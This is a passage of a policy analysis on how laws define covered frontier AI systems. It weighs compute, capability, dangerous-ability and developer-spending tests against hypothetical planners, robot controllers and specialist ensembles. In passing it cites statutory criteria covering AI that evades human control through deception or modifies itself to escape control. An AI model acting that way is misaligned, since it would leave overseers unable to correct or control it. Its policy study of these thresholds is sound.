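The 50 specialists could likewise qualify as one system, but only if they were very good. The group of small models that matched GPT-5 on image questions would probably not qualify in December 2026, because GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and competing developers had surpassed it by the end of that year.

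The auditing proposal is also clearer about who counts as a developer when one company connects models made by others. A company is a developer if it significantly extends a model's abilities, for example by adding tools, but not if it only integrates other companies' systems. A company that adds a router to five other companies' specialist models would therefore be a developer if the combined system could do much more than the best model alone.

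For the language model with daily updates, a tester would measure its current abilities instead of adding up months of compute. The model could leave the category while still improving if the best models improved faster. Testing every customer's copy would still be impractical.

The planner and the controller would again score badly. Researchers could add robotics tests, and some language models can already take them by controlling simulated arms. But if two of 20 benchmarks involved robots, a controller with perfect scores on both and zero on the rest would average 10%. The Forum's definition might cover the all-purpose planner through a high-risk assessment, such as a test that involves attacking a simulated network. It would not cover the planner trained only for hacking, because that planner isn't general-purpose.

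Brundage and colleagues recognise that a system trained on certain kinds of data could be dangerous despite poor general scores, and they suggest additional thresholds for specific risks.

### Dangerous abilities

Executive Order 14110 shows what a threshold for specific risks might look like. Part of its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" covered models that showed, or "could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples:

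- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws
- evading human control through deception

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

On its own, this risk clause would cover the planner trained only for hacking, which all the other definitions leave out. It would cover the all-purpose planner if its simulated attacks worked on real networks, but not a planner that had practised only games. It would cover the robot controller if a non-expert could use it to do the laboratory work for a chemical weapon, but not if it could only fold laundry.

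The clause could also distinguish among the 50 specialists, since the network-security model might qualify while the contract-law model did not. But testing each specialist separately could miss a danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a highly capable agent without knowledge of biological threats and a weaker model with that knowledge. Neither might be very dangerous alone, but together they could be. A tester would have to examine the whole group, as with the problem solver and its library.

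The words "easily modified" help the definition cover systems that keep learning after release. If a customer could teach its copy of a model dangerous laboratory skills with 0.05% of the original compute, the developer's model would arguably meet the definition before any customer tried. Under this interpretation, the definition could also cover many ordinary language models, depending on how much work counts as easy.

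The full definition in the executive order would have lost some of these advantages because it also required broad data, at least tens of billions of parameters and usefulness in a wide range of contexts. It described the covered models as generally using self-supervision. The hacking planner's data are narrow, and both planners learn from rewards. The robot controller's 50 billion parameters would meet the size requirement, but a smaller controller with the same skills would not be covered.

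To apply the risk clause, someone has to measure how much harm the system would help people do. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* calls this even harder than measuring general ability. A tester can't ask volunteers to make a nerve agent, so the test has to use a harmless substitute that requires similar skills. Testing the robot would also require a laboratory or an accurate simulation of one.

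Developers usually can't make these measurements before training, and dangerous abilities may emerge during it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that such a definition would discourage developers from looking for danger. If a bad test result brings a company under the law, it can avoid the law by not running the test. They think a trigger based on clearly dangerous abilities might still be reasonable, but recommend caution while researchers disagree about how to recognise those abilities.

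A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines a more extreme kind of danger. In U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), "artificial superintelligence" is AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, all three of these characteristics:

1. It can operate autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments and pursue broad objectives.
2. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.
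3. It could potentially modify or enhance itself in ways that might plausibly escape human control.

None of the five systems, as specified, meets all three conditions. The problem solver adds to its own library and the language model changes every day, so both modify themselves in some way, but nothing in their descriptions suggests that they surpass people at most tasks. A hacking planner could become extremely dangerous without meeting the second condition.

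The bill uses training compute, not this definition, to determine which developers it covers. Its duties apply to developers of any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the data or purpose. They would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, which would help Congress judge whether AI might reach superintelligence. The Secretary of Energy could propose a replacement for the compute definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it.

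### The size of the developer

A definition based on the developer requires no test of the model. The three state laws already use one, the $500 million revenue test, for their heavier duties. Revenue is easy to measure and known before training. But a laboratory working on a new architecture may spend years on research before it has anything to sell.

For example, Ineffable Intelligence, David Silver's reinforcement learning company, is working on a combination of two of the unfamiliar designs, a self-taught planner and a system that keeps learning. Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026) describes the company's goal as a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund that invested in the company, expects Ineffable's systems to learn continuously.

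The company had no product or revenue in July 2026, according to Huxiu's *分批次融资模式让AI初创公司估值虚高，员工期权价值受损* (2026), a Chinese republication of a Forbes article. But Stanciuc (2026) had already reported in June, in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, that the company would use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and have Google Cloud as its infrastructure partner.

Several other laboratories are working on world models. AMI Labs, led by former Meta scientist Yann LeCun, has raised $1.03 billion (Tech Times, *Yann LeCun World Models Bet*, 2026). Odyssey raised $310 million in June (Dotson, *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation*, 2026). Emulate, founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, was in talks in September to raise up to $700 million (Dina, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*,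 2026).

The last column of the table shows how much training each sum would buy at $70 million per 10^26 operations, if the company spent all of it on training.

| Laboratory | Main approach | Funding | Training compute it could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence | Reinforcement learning | $1.1 billion | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| AMI Labs | World models | $1.03 billion | 1.5 × 10^27 |
| Emulate | World models | Up to $700 million, under discussion | 10^27 |
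| Odyssey | World models | $310 million in its latest round | 4.4 × 10^26 |

Each could afford to train a model above the American compute threshold long before it had $500 million in revenue. Begeek's *World models* (2026) reports that the commercial uses of world models are still unclear and that even some partners and suppliers don't know exactly what these companies plan to sell. If one trained a frontier model before reaching that revenue, the state laws would impose only their lighter duties.

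The FRONTIER Act adds a spending test but keeps a revenue test. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a large frontier developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months, counting its affiliates. A company with no revenue would not qualify even if it spent $5 billion. A laboratory that spent $300 million a year would also not qualify, however long it kept doing so, because its spending over any 36 months would total only $900 million.

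Dropping the revenue condition would bring in Ineffable and AMI Labs once they had spent most of their money, and could also bring in companies whose research failed. The Next Web's *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver’s Ineffable Intelligence* notes that reinforcement learning has done best in games and other settings with clear ways to win and has struggled in open-ended ones.

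A spending test needs accounting rules too. Huxiu explains that investments from large technology companies often come with chips or cloud services. The FRONTIER Act counts "amounts paid or incurred", so a laboratory might argue that computing resources it received in exchange for shares don't count. A company's market value would be an even less reliable measure. Investors bought into Ineffable at two prices about a month apart, one more than 70 times the other.

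### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and make the company the main subject of regulation. Their sample law applies to a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. A company can tell from its budget whether the law applies to it before it trains anything.

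They compare AI developers to banks. A drug usually doesn't become riskier after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. The language model with daily updates is more like the financial product, because its risk depends on what the developer keeps doing.

Once a company is covered, it could report regularly on new abilities and dangerous behaviour in all its models and systems. Nobody would have to decide whether the problem solver's library is part of a model, whether 50 specialists are one model, or when an updated model becomes a new one. The rules could also address risks that model definitions miss, such as the theft of a secret training method.

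The sample law keeps some of the older wording. The research that counts towards the $1 billion must involve training on "extensive, diverse datasets" and aim at a "wide range of intellectual tasks". A planner's developer could argue that simulated experience isn't a dataset, and a robot company could argue that packing boxes isn't an intellectual task. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the wording only as an illustration, so a legislature could replace "datasets" with "data or experience" and remove "intellectual".

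Companies might also try to avoid the threshold by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one. That approach covers a parent company and its subsidiaries, but not five independent companies that each train ten specialists.

The more serious problem is that dangerous systems may be cheap to train. At $70 million per 10^26 operations, training each of the five systems would cost far less than $1 billion, so a company-based law would cover a system only if its developer also spent heavily on other research. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that they don't have a very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier, although they think the largest developers would need special rules anyway.

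### How each definition sorts the systems

The table takes its relative definition from the auditing proposal and applies the executive order's risk clause without its other conditions. The last column gives the cost of computing alone, for comparison with a $1 billion spending test.

| System | As capable as a large 2024 model | Within a year of the best | Dangerous ability | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
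| All-purpose planner | No, because it can't answer written tests | Probably not | Yes, if its attacks work on real networks | $217 million |
| Planner trained only for hacking | No | No | Yes | $210 million |
| Robot controller | No, because it can't answer written tests | Probably not | Only if it can do dangerous laboratory work | $2 million |
| Problem solver | Unclear | Yes, if the whole system scores well enough | Yes, if its library contains effective attack programs | $211 million |
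| Language model with daily updates | Yes, from release | Depends on its latest score | Depends on its abilities and how easily users can add more | $93 million after a year |
| 50 specialists | Probably not in 2026 | Yes, if the group scores well enough | Some of them, or the group | $140 million |

The dangerous-ability definition comes closest to the purpose of the laws, but it gives the least warning and depends on tests that developers might prefer not to run. A legislature could address the second problem by using two definitions in sequence. The law would require any company that spent more than a set amount on AI development to test its systems for dangerous abilities, so skipping the tests would be a violation. The results would determine whether heavier duties applied.

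Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss another combination, in which training one model with more than 10^26 operations would bring all of a company's risky activities under the law. A company with a frontier language model would also have to manage the risks of its robot controllers and planners, however little compute they used, but the law would still not cover a company that made only robots.

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop a definition based on risk-relevant abilities and update it regularly. For the planner and the controller, that definition would need tests that don't require written answers. A spending test low enough to reach the controller's developer could also reach thousands of ordinary software companies that can afford a $2 million training run.
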